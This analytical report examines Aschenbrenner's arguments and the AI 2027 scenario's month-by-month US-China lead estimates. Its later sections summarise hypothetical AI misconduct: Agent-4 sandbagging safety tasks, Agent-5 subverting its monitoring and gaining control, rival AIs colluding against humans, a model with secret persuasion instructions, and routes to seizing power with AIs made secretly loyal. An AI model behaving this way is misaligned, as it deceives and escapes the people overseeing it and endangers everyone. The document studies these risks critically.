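A stolen model would do even more damage if it could do AI research, because China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion the same day, even if it had been far behind. By the formula above, a follower that advances by one OOM a year needs a year to close a remaining 10x gap, but one that advances by five OOMs a year needs about ten weeks (own arithmetic). China might then overtake the United States by building more data centres and taking less care.

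Aschenbrenner backs this up with a criminal case in which a Google engineer copied company code into a notes application, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. He also notes that Google DeepMind, which may have the best security of the AI companies, admitted that its security was at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4.

Aschenbrenner argues that theft is easy, yet the Chinese model was more than a year late. He thinks the Chinese government had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, so its spies had not made a full effort. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would also have been of little use without the recipe behind it. That may be right, but it makes his claim about theft hard to test, because a long Chinese lag is consistent both with strong security and with weak security that nobody has yet tried hard to break.

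Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the lead is worth protecting even if security slows American research by 10%. A leader slowed that much loses about a month of its lead every ten months to a rival moving at the leader's original speed (our arithmetic), while the theft of a finished model could erase the whole lead at once. But a private company probably cannot keep out a determined state. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%.

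### Six months of caution

Aschenbrenner's example of using a lead is a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure the AI systems are safe. He also mentions putting a large share of the project's computing power into safety research. If the follower keeps moving at the leader's earlier pace, a six-month delay cuts a two-year lead to 18 months and a one-year lead to six months, while a project that was two months ahead ends up four months behind (own arithmetic). A project would therefore need a lead of just over six months to stay ahead after the delay, but he never discusses leads between two months and a year.

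"No margin at all" may be too strong a description of a two-month lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if full precautions would delay a project by six months, a two-month lead over a bitter enemy still leaves time for a third of them, by this report's own calculation. Two thirds of the risk would then remain.

A lead over China also doesn't improve safety if American companies are racing one another. Aschenbrenner expects two or three leading companies and says they would have to coordinate before any of them could slow down. This is one of his reasons for wanting the government to combine them.

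Kannegieter thinks there is another way to get time for safety, because AGI will probably not arrive by 2027. He argues that Aschenbrenner takes several things on faith: that GPT-4 is comparable to a bright high-school student, that language models can reason, and that developers will find enough good data and stop models from making things up. If AGI took another ten years, researchers would have more time for safety work and governments would have more time to build trust. Kannegieter also warns that leaders who believe in an existential race can justify almost anything, as they did during the red scares and the Vietnam War. He points out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis.

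Some of his technical evidence is out of date. He relied heavily on a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on them using a very large amount of computing power. His worry about panic holds up better, because it does not depend on what models can do. But a later date would not by itself make the lead longer or shorter, and two projects close together in 2034 would face the same dilemma.

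### What he fears from a dictator, and the chain of command he wants

Aschenbrenner fears what a single ruler could do with superintelligence. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse orders or rebel. With superintelligence, a ruler could have millions of robot police, an army programmed to obey, near-perfect lie detectors, and AI systems that check every citizen for signs of dissent. No coup or uprising could then succeed, and the regime might last forever.

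Aschenbrenner has the Chinese Communist Party in mind, but the mechanism isn't specific to China. He writes that whoever controls superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on government control, he thinks the head of a private AI company might be able to do this without the staff's cooperation, because AI would be doing most of their work.

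Aschenbrenner proposes putting the American government in charge of AGI development. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies will "voluntarily" merge their efforts into a national project, perhaps under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He trusts this arrangement more than a company because courts, laws, elected bodies and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state. He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested.

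But several of these restraints work only because a government needs people to carry out its orders. Aschenbrenner himself argues, when discussing dictators, that robots and AI systems remove this need. An army programmed for perfect obedience could not refuse an illegal order as a general can, whether it served Washington or Beijing. His comparison with nuclear weapons is weak for the same reason, since a president who has them still needs people to police cities and staff the civil service.

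Aschenbrenner proposes some specific checks on the project. Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars in spending, and the Senate might confirm the project's senior officials. He wants to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb without the knowledge of Congress or even the vice president. He would also bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent.

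These checks have force while the project needs money that Congress can refuse, or chips and chipmaking machines that allies can withhold. Congress and the allies lose much of that power if the project reaches the industrial explosion Aschenbrenner expects, with robot factories that can produce what it used to buy. The Quebec precedent is not very reassuring either, since Congress passed a law in 1946, after the war was won, that ended most nuclear sharing with Britain.

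Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances should look like. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes some. The project would have to report when it reaches certain amounts of computing power or finds worrying capabilities, whistleblowers would be protected, and either technical staff or leaders could start a pause. Reports are an outside check only if they go to a body that can verify them and that the project's leaders cannot simply ignore. Whistleblower protection and pauses started by staff would become less useful as AI systems took over the staff's work.

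Other critics doubt that the government will take over at all. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about progress and military importance, but argues that they don't make a national project inevitable. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by May 2026 most of the technical forecasts he examined had come true or were on track. He also found that the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so it is too early to call his prediction of a national project wrong. If the technology arrives on schedule without such a project, control will stay with the heads of the companies, which is what Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid.

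### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner does not think a treaty between equals would be stable. If a few months' lead can be decisive, each side has a strong reason to cheat, because a secret crash programme could win the race before the other side noticed. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which were stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating.

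He would therefore wait until the United States is clearly going to win, and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs or use superintelligence offensively against it. In return, China would give up its own superintelligence project and accept limits on dangerous uses of AI. He thinks China would agree because it would know it could not win.

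China has a reason to keep racing until the outcome is clear, and then a reason to attack. Aschenbrenner notes that there will be a big incentive to disable the enemy's data centres before its advantage becomes irreversible. A two-year lead could give China up to two years to decide whether to attack. He hopes the offer will come early enough to prevent an attack, but the American advantage must also be clear enough by then for China to give up.

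If the United States has a two-year lead and China accepts the deal, very little outside the United States could check its power. The allies would keep whatever influence their factories and agreements gave them, and any other check would have to come from American institutions. China would have given up its project in exchange for promises about how the United States would use its own. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence defeats nuclear deterrence, China could not make the United States keep those promises.

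## AI 2027: how far behind the rivals are, month by month

Aschenbrenner described what leads of different lengths would allow, but he did not forecast how the American lead would change from month to month. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to do that in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Their scenario starts in mid-2025 and gives the distance between OpenBrain and its rivals, including the Chinese company DeepCent, at several points. They wrote one period at a time by asking what would happen next, and many times they reached an ending, scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

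AI 2027 follows a single storyline until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using an AI that may be working against it. The table shows how far behind OpenBrain its rivals are up to that vote, and includes OpenBrain's progress multiplier where the scenario gives one.

| Date | Follower | Position relative to OpenBrain | OpenBrain's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
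| Late 2025 | "The others" | 3 to 9 months behind | – |
| Early 2026 | Several developers | Public models match or beat OpenBrain's last public model | 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent | About six months behind | – |
| January 2027 | – | – | 3 |
| March 2027 | DeepCent, with a stolen model | No figure | 4 |
| June 2027 | – | – | 10 |
| July 2027 | Other American companies | Public models approach what OpenBrain had in January | – |
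| August 2027 | DeepCent | Two months behind | 25 |
| September 2027 | DeepCent | Two months behind | 50 |
| October 2027 | DeepCent | Two months behind | – |

OpenBrain sells its models Agent-0 in 2025 and Agent-1 in 2026, but keeps Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 for its own research. Of those three, it releases only a smaller version of Agent-3.

OpenBrain's lead over its domestic rivals hardly changes. They start 3 to 9 months behind, and in July 2027 their public models are about six months behind OpenBrain's private ones. The July gap could be four months instead, because the July entry mentions OpenBrain's "automated coder from January" but the scenario's list of milestones dates the first superhuman coder to March.

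The foreign lead changes much more, from six months in mid-2026 to two months a year later.

### Where "3 to 9 months" and "six months" come from

AI 2027 gives no note, source or calculation for the range of 3 to 9 months. The range appears in a parenthesis that mainly explains why the scenario uses an invented company. "The others" in that parenthesis might include DeepCent as well as the American companies.

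Kokotajlo and his co-authors give a reason for the six months. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model competitive with OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier, in December 2024. They think the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for a long time and had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out. They are probably right, since OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1.

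This supports a lag of several months, but not specifically six. It also concerns a single pair of models, about a year and a half before the scenario uses the figure. Yi-Large, the Chinese model Aschenbrenner mentioned in 2024, took more than a year to match GPT-4. Extrapolating from that model would have given DeepCent a much longer lag.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) also puts China about six months behind the best internal American models until early 2027. This is not independent evidence, because Romeo Dean co-wrote the scenario and takes the figure from it.

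### Shares of the world's computing power

The authors did much more work on computing power. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. It forecasts that the world total will grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, and that the leading company's share will rise from about 5% to 20% over roughly the same period.

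Dean derives the 5% from OpenAI's reported costs, which suggest that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024. He estimates that it had 460,000 by the end of the year, out of 8.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The 20% is a projection that depends on how much investors will spend, and Dean assumes that OpenAI stays in the lead. He calls his forecasts of total production and of shares "uncertain but informed". He is less confident about how the leader will divide its computing power between training, experiments and other uses, and calls that forecast a best guess.

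The projected growth in the leader's share looks about right so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's share therefore grew by a factor of about 1.5 in a year (own arithmetic), roughly the rate Dean projected.

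For mid-2026, *AI 2027* gives China 12% of the world's computing power, or three million H100-equivalents. China has added half of that since mid-2025: about 450,000 from smuggled chips, 800,000 from Huawei's chips and 250,000 from legal imports. The Chinese government then starts to merge its AI companies around DeepCent. The merged group initially has almost half of the country's computing power, or about 6% of the world's (own calculation).

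By August 2027, China's share of computing power is down to 10%, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. The main text says almost all Chinese computing power now goes to DeepCent, but the figures in a note add up to only 75%. OpenBrain therefore has between 2 and 2.7 times as much as DeepCent (our calculation).

*Why America Wins*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explains why the group compares single projects rather than countries. It argues that AI capability depends on how much computing power one project can concentrate. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world total, so if China pooled its chips and the United States did not, China could catch up or even take the lead. The post assumes that China has 15% of the world's computing power and pools 10 percentage points of it, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. It concludes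 that America would have a "modest compute lead". China's total is higher here than in the scenario, but the share that goes to DeepCent is the same.

Converting these shares of chips into months requires a further assumption. If effective compute grows at its ordinary pace of about tenfold a year, a project with ten times the effective compute of another is a year ahead. Dean gives the leader 14% of the world total while it trains Agent-2, from April 2026 to March 2027. Against DeepCent's 6%, that is a lead of about four and a half months. If OpenAI had 5% and DeepSeek 1% at the end of 2024, the same conversion gives a lead of more than eight months, yet R1 was probably only about four months behind (own arithmetic). So six months is a reasonable guess, but computing power alone does not predict the lag very well.

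The Chinese share may also be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Dean counts not only the chips Chinese companies own but also about half of those in his "rest of the world" category, because many are in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thinks Chinese companies probably use them or smuggle them home.

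China's share also depends on the unit. The *Compute Forecast* of a later scenario about Europe cites the same Epoch database for a Chinese share of 11.5%, measured in gigawatts of electricity. Older chips need more electricity for the same work, so a country that relies on them has a larger share of the electricity than of the computing. Dean's figures are for processing performance, so the 5% is the closer comparison. If China had 5% and pooled half of it, the conversion above would put DeepCent about nine months behind, twice the lag calculated from the scenario's figures (own arithmetic).

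In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, a reader argued that companies might slow their build-out in 2027 because Nvidia planned a much larger version of its Rubin chip about a year after the first. A co-author agreed, and said he had written the forecast before he knew about the larger version. A slower American build-out would probably reduce OpenBrain's advantage, since DeepCent relies less on Nvidia's newest chips.

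### The theft and the leaks

In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. The scenario includes no figure for DeepCent's lag in the following months, but the theft must cut it to roughly the time DeepCent needs to get Agent-2 running well. According to a note, that takes about a month, partly because Agent-2 helps solve the technical problems. The US president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious damage because DeepCent has already cut its main site off from outside networks.

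The lag would then depend on how fast each side improves the same model. OpenBrain has about twice the computing power, but DeepCent keeps getting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. Dean assumes that in 2026 about 1% of the 2,000 employees with access to the most important secrets are passing them on, or about 20 people (own arithmetic). He bases the rate loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. Only one spy still has access by May 2027, and the American government catches that spy in August by wiretapping OpenBrain's staff. By then DeepCent has learned how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4, but from then on it has to train its own models.

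The estimated number of spies is based on little more than that historical comparison and some anonymous polls of security professionals, but DeepCent's position depends heavily on it. OpenBrain had a multiplier of 3 with Agent-2 in January and didn't reach 10 until June, with Agent-3. DeepCent, with half as much computing power, reaches 10 in August by improving the stolen Agent-2. It could hardly do that without the secrets behind Agent-3.

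OpenBrain's multipliers are partly guesses too. In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland got the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder by estimating how much time such a coder would save at each stage of research. They based the 25 for a superhuman AI researcher mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Their median estimate for the time between the two milestones is 0.3 years, but they give a 10% chance that it takes more than 0.95 years. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch put the median at 0.55 years.

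The documents sometimes disagree. The scenario gives a multiplier of 4 for March, but the takeoff forecast gives 5. Dean gives an average of 50 for July to September, although the scenario reaches 50 only in September. The documents don't explain where DeepCent's 10 comes from.

### Can DeepCent stay two months behind?

DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, yet the lag is still two months in October. DeepCent can hold the lag at two months if it moves as fast as OpenBrain did two months earlier. OpenBrain's multiplier in June was also 10, so DeepCent seems able to keep up.

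But a multiplier only compares a project with what the same project would do without AI. Comparing two projects also requires their *unaided pace*, the speed at which each would improve its algorithms with its current chips and only human researchers. The scenario does not give this for either side.

Let u be DeepCent's unaided pace as a fraction of OpenBrain's, and c the growth of its computing power relative to OpenBrain's. Better algorithms and more computing power each supply half of ordinary progress, so

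OpenBrain's speed in June = (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5

DeepCent's speed in August = (10u + c) / 2

Change in the lag per month (dL/dt) = 1 − (DeepCent's speed in August / OpenBrain's speed in June) = 1 − (10u + c) / 11

If computing power grows equally fast on both sides (c = 1), the lag changes as follows. The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that DeepCent keeps the same relative speed until October.

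| DeepCent's unaided pace, relative to OpenBrain's | Change in the lag, per month | Lag in October |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 2.0 months |
| 80% | +0.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 63% | +0.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 50% | +0.5 months | 2.9 months |

The lag therefore stays at two months only if, without AI, DeepCent's researchers would be as fast as OpenBrain's. That is hard to believe, because researchers need computing power for experiments and DeepCent has half as much. If research speed rose with the square root of computing power, DeepCent's research speed without AI would be about 71% of OpenBrain's, and the lag would grow by about a quarter of a month every month.

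DeepCent would also have to keep accelerating. To be two months behind in October, it would need the speed OpenBrain had in August. If the two companies would progress equally fast without AI help, DeepCent would have to raise its multiplier from 10 to 25 in two months, without spies and under tighter export controls. AI 2027 says the gap is more likely to lengthen than to shorten under these conditions, so it does not seem to treat two months as stable either.

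The August entry also says that DeepCent is moving at "half the pace of OpenBrain". OpenBrain's total speed in August is 13 times normal, and half of that is 6.5, which is faster than OpenBrain's own speed of 5.5 in June. If "half" is exact, DeepCent's lag would shrink by about a fifth of a month every month (own arithmetic), even though OpenBrain is twice as fast. The figure is probably rounded, since 10 divided by 25 is 0.4.

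If DeepCent draws level in February and then always moves at two thirds of the speed OpenBrain had at the same stage, the resulting lags come close to all those *AI 2027* gives after the theft. The lag grows by a third of a month every month, reaching 2.0 months in August, 2.3 in September, 2.7 in October and 3.0 in November. The November figure matches the one *AI 2027* gives in the ending where the race continues. In August, this assumption corresponds to an unaided pace of about 63%. *AI 2027* may not have used this calculation, but the results suggest that its numbers are roughly consistent and that the "two months" in October should be nearer to three.

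If the stated figures were exact, DeepCent would have made no progress between October and November, because its stated lag grows from two months to three.

A constant two-month lag means a growing gap in capability as OpenBrain's progress speeds up. In August, the lag equals about a year and a half of ordinary progress, and in October more than three and a half years (own arithmetic, assuming the progress multiplier rises steadily between the stated values and stays at 50 or more after September). DeepCent's best chance would be for OpenBrain to run out of improvements. According to the September entry, OpenBrain will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's design, so DeepCent could gain on it if the next design took a while to arrive.

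### American rivals with half the world's chips

In August 2027, the other American companies together have 50% of the world's computing power, two and a half times as much as OpenBrain and five times as much as China, but they play almost no part in the story. In July, they ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president sides with OpenBrain. After that, they matter mainly because the government might take their data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. AI 2027 concedes in a note that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted.

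It is not obvious why the rivals should be so far behind. Dean projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will have 20% of the world's computing power, Google's AGI effort 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%. At the ordinary pace, the leader's computing advantage over Google is worth a little over one month (own arithmetic). In Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably both led in computing power.

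The rest of the domestic lead would have to come from better algorithms. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster, which raises the company's overall rate of progress to 1.25 times normal. A rival progressing at the normal rate would fall 0.2 months further behind every month, or about 2.4 months in a year (own arithmetic). But the rivals have AI assistants too, so they would fall behind more slowly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also predicts a smaller speed-up from AI in the period before coding is fully automated than the group had assumed for the scenario.

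Leaks should help OpenBrain's American rivals at least as much as they help China. In May 2027, OpenBrain's employees still go to parties in San Francisco and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Yet only DeepCent seems to benefit. Its stolen copy of Agent-2 explains how it can be ahead of American companies that have more chips, but not why those companies are still several months behind OpenBrain in 2027 despite the leaks.

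### Is China too weak in the scenario, or too strong?

One objection to AI 2027 is that it makes too much of China's chip shortage. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that a country with less total computing power can still build competitive models, because even American companies use only a fraction of theirs to train their best models. The shortage would mainly keep China from offering AI as widely or trying as many approaches. R1 fits this argument, since DeepSeek built it with far fewer chips than OpenAI had.

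The argument may get weaker during a takeoff, when trying many approaches becomes more important. In Dean's forecast, the share of the leader's computing power that goes to training falls from 40% in 2026 to 22% in the third quarter of 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 6% to 28%. AI systems can then produce far more ideas than the company can test. A rival with half the chips can test about half as many, however skilled its engineers are. Dean's figures for 2027 are guesses, but the reasoning would hold for any takeoff limited by experiments.

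Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, later estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and that the gap is growing. In the scenario, it has seven times as much in August 2027. If the gap were tenfold and OpenBrain's share of the American total stayed the same, OpenBrain would have nearly three times as much computing power as DeepCent, even if DeepCent used every chip in China (own arithmetic).

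China's policy in the scenario may also be too ambitious. In mid-2026, China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits the country fully to the race and starts merging its AI companies. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI rather than to achieve AGI. If he is right, the government has less reason to pool the country's chips or to risk a confrontation by stealing a model. DeepCent would then have neither Agent-2 nor 10% of the world's computing power, and would probably be much more than two months behind by August 2027.

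## AI 2027: who ends up in control in the two endings

The storyline of *AI 2027* splits in October 2027, when OpenBrain's safety researchers have reason to think that Agent-4, the AI that now does most of the company's research, is working against them. They found that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improved their performance on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But each finding could have an innocent explanation.

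A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, already worried that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful, expands its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when employees protest.

The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would reverse the decision.

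### How a two-month lead becomes a reason to continue

The worried researchers want OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and use that to design a new system that humans can understand, even if it is less capable. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In September, OpenBrain's leaders had already reasoned that pausing alone could hand China the lead, "and with it, control over the future". Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

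1. Replacing Agent-4 with something safer would take at least two months.
2. DeepCent would not stop in the meantime, so it would catch up.
3. Whoever is ahead when superintelligence arrives will control the future.
4. So a pause would give China control of the future.

The third step is the weakest, because being ahead gives a country control only if its AI follows instructions. DeepCent's AI turns out to be misaligned in both endings, so China would not have gained control by overtaking OpenBrain. The committee cannot know this in October, but it is meeting because OpenBrain's AI may not be following instructions, and it has no reason to assume that DeepCent, which has fewer safety experts, has done better.

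The argument also depends on China refusing a joint pause. The opponents of a slowdown mention a treaty, but they dismiss both a treaty and military strikes on the Chinese project as extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

In the AI Futures Project's short version of the scenario, the OpenBrain leaders and senior defence officials who make the decision have another motive to continue, because they would lose a lot of power if they slowed the research down. Some of them might have voted to continue even with a much longer lead.

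### The race ending: a longer lead and no human in control

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then builds its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has perhaps ten human researchers who specialise in keeping such systems under control. In November, OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company.

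DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader realises that the United States may soon be able to overthrow his government, and his safety experts have convinced him that AI systems might escape human control. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The president agrees, and the race continues.

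It is hard to think of a lead that would have persuaded OpenBrain's leaders or the Oversight Committee to pause. In October, OpenBrain keeps going because its lead is too short, but by November its leaders see no reason to stop because they are ahead. The Oversight Committee still cites the short lead in November, giving the fact that China is only a few months behind as one reason to trust Agent-5 with more autonomy.

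AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. That is two months after the vote, so the time left to change course was about as long as the lead the committee wanted to protect.

Agent-5 gains effective control without a coup. It gives excellent advice to members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. By mid-2028 the president and the committee are still formally in charge, and Agent-5 needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the system meant to monitor it.

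Agent-5's close rival, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2, does not act as a check on it. In early 2028 only DeepCent-2 understands what is happening, because it recognises in Agent-5's behaviour what it would do itself. But it is no more loyal to humans than Agent-5 is, and the two agree to support each other against them. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 they arrange a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival and kills almost everyone in 2030.

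### The slowdown ending: how OpenBrain spends its lead

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, which makes it hard for them to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside experts, who question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a model that has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would notice if it started plotting.

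This reduces OpenBrain's overall speed by about 70% (own arithmetic). Agent-4 multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by 70, while Safer-1 starts with a multiplier of 20, and overall speed also depends on growth in computing power. DeepCent might now be faster than OpenBrain, since it probably needed a multiplier of at least 25 to be only two months behind in October.

| Date | DeepCent in the race ending | DeepCent in the slowdown ending |
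|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Two months behind | Two months behind |
| November 2027 | Three months behind | Catching up |
| December 2027 | No figure | Level with OpenBrain |
| February 2028 | No figure | Multiplier of 150, against OpenBrain's 200 |
| April 2028 | – | Close behind, no figure |
| July 2028 | – | Weaker than OpenBrain, no figure |

By December, OpenBrain has used up its lead. In January 2028 it has Safer-2, which has the goals its makers intended and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the detour took about three months. DeepCent was two months behind in October, so it should have reached Agent-4's level in December, a month before OpenBrain. But the scenario has the two companies level in December. One possible reason is that American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25%, which would stretch two months to 2.7 (own arithmetic).

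By February, OpenBrain is slightly ahead again. If its multiplier grew at a steady rate from about 70 in January to 200 in February, it passed 150 about eight days before reaching 200. At that speed, eight days equal roughly two years of ordinary progress (own calculation, which treats the multiplier as a measure of capability). The AI Futures Project later wrote that China lags by three to six months through 2028 in the scenario. That might fit the race ending, but not the slowdown ending, where China has caught up completely by December.

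DeepCent also suspects that its AI is misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling behind. Chinese leaders order the company to use a safety method that takes little time, and the method does not work.

In April 2028, OpenBrain has a superintelligence called Safer-4, and AIs have done most of its safety testing. Some people on the alignment team beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. OpenBrain had agreed to a delay only once, the previous October, and after that its lead was gone.

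### Taking the other American companies' computers

In August 2027, two months before the vote, the White House drew up its plan to give OpenBrain the trailing American companies' data centres if the American lead came under threat. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50% without requiring any new chips, and so increase its advantage over DeepCent from twofold to fivefold.

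The government never carries out the plan in the race ending. In the slowdown ending it does so in November, because the pause is using up the lead and OpenBrain wants to protect what remains. The president negotiates with the heads of the other companies, who don't share OpenBrain's confidence in its safety record and want to keep some power. In return for a place in the project, they accept token payments and agree not to sue. The government effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

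After this, OpenBrain's domestic lead no longer matters, because no other American company is building AGI. The government has ended domestic competition in response to a foreign threat, and OpenBrain's American rivals have lost their independence so that OpenBrain can be cautious. The shorter the lead over foreign projects, the stronger the case for doing this, and any pause for safety shortens that lead.

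The merger helps OpenBrain by raising its computing power from twice DeepCent's to five times as much. At the ordinary pace of progress, that increase equals a little under five months of work, but at Safer-1's speed OpenBrain would make that much progress in about two weeks (own arithmetic). The lasting benefit is that OpenBrain can run more experiments. By this time AIs do all the research on both sides, so DeepCent can no longer make up for its shortage of chips with brilliant human researchers.

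A deal with China might have protected the companies as well as the pause. In December, with the two projects level, China wants a mutual slowdown because it fears that OpenBrain's extra computing power will soon give the United States an insurmountable lead. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other to comply. In February, Safer-3 lists a compromise with China among the president's options, but he chooses to try to win. Across the two endings, China seeks a slowdown once when it is three months behind and once when it is level, and fails to get one both times.

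### Who commands the AI systems after the merger

Before the merger, OpenBrain's AIs follow a document called the Spec, which is vague about who gives the orders but seems to put the company's leadership at the top. Afterwards the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives, some of them from the companies OpenBrain has absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the president. It adopts several rules:

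- Any change to the Spec needs the approval of the full committee.
- An order the committee has formally approved outranks an order from one of the project's leaders, and a leader's order outranks one from anybody else on the project.
- The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the records of all conversations with the most powerful AIs, so nobody can secretly use them to plot against the others.

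These rules protect the committee's members from one another but give no power to anyone outside it. The merger has replaced competition between companies with rivalry inside one committee. Executives from the absorbed companies might still object to what OpenBrain wants, but some have thought so little about superintelligence that they accept positions that will hardly matter within months.

The 2028 presidential election shows how much depends on the committee's good will. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee gives both major parties equal access to it, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might tell the press if it didn't. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress is too slow, and wins easily. This reply satisfies most voters, who have already been using a public version of Safer-4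 that has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

Foreign governments also lose their ability to resist. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China, and Safer-4 promises it a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, the AIs help Chinese protesters overthrow the Communist Party without bloodshed, and other countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls. OpenBrain led by perhaps a week in February 2028, and two years later the American side controls the world. It wins because it has more computing power and an AI that obeys it, and because China trusted DeepCent-2.

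### Could the committee, or one of its members, seize power?

In November 2027, some of OpenBrain's leaders are already fantasising about taking over the world. They could secretly change the Spec so that the AIs pretend to obey everyone but are really loyal to a small group. They justify this to themselves as self-defence. An executive thinks he has to act before the president makes the AIs personally loyal to himself, and the president thinks nobody voted for the chief executive. Much like the two governments, each man wants to move first because the other might.

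Nobody tries it in the scenario. Some object on moral grounds, and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Secret loyalties are also hard to hide in Safer-1, because people can read its reasoning. By February, however, the latest model, Safer-3, is not fully transparent to humans, who have to rely on Safer-2 to check it.

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe how such a seizure of power could work. Once an army of drones and robots is stronger than the human army, whoever commands the AIs that run the drones and robots can carry out a coup. A leader could also replace officials with loyal AIs, deny political opponents good advice, or give them subtly harmful advice. The result might still look like a democracy while the AIs fake the elections or manipulate public opinion.

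If the Spec tells the AIs to obey the chief executive, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this would probably be legal, so an AI that had learned to follow the law might obey. They suggest training AIs to refuse such requests, testing military systems to make sure they would not support a coup, and giving many people access to the same capabilities.

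AI 2027 argues in another appendix that the committee cannot keep the real power while leaving democratic politics mostly alone. People will eventually realise how powerful it is and demand that it return control to democratic institutions. The committee then has to give up its power or end democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members. If it chooses to keep power, it could probably do so indefinitely.

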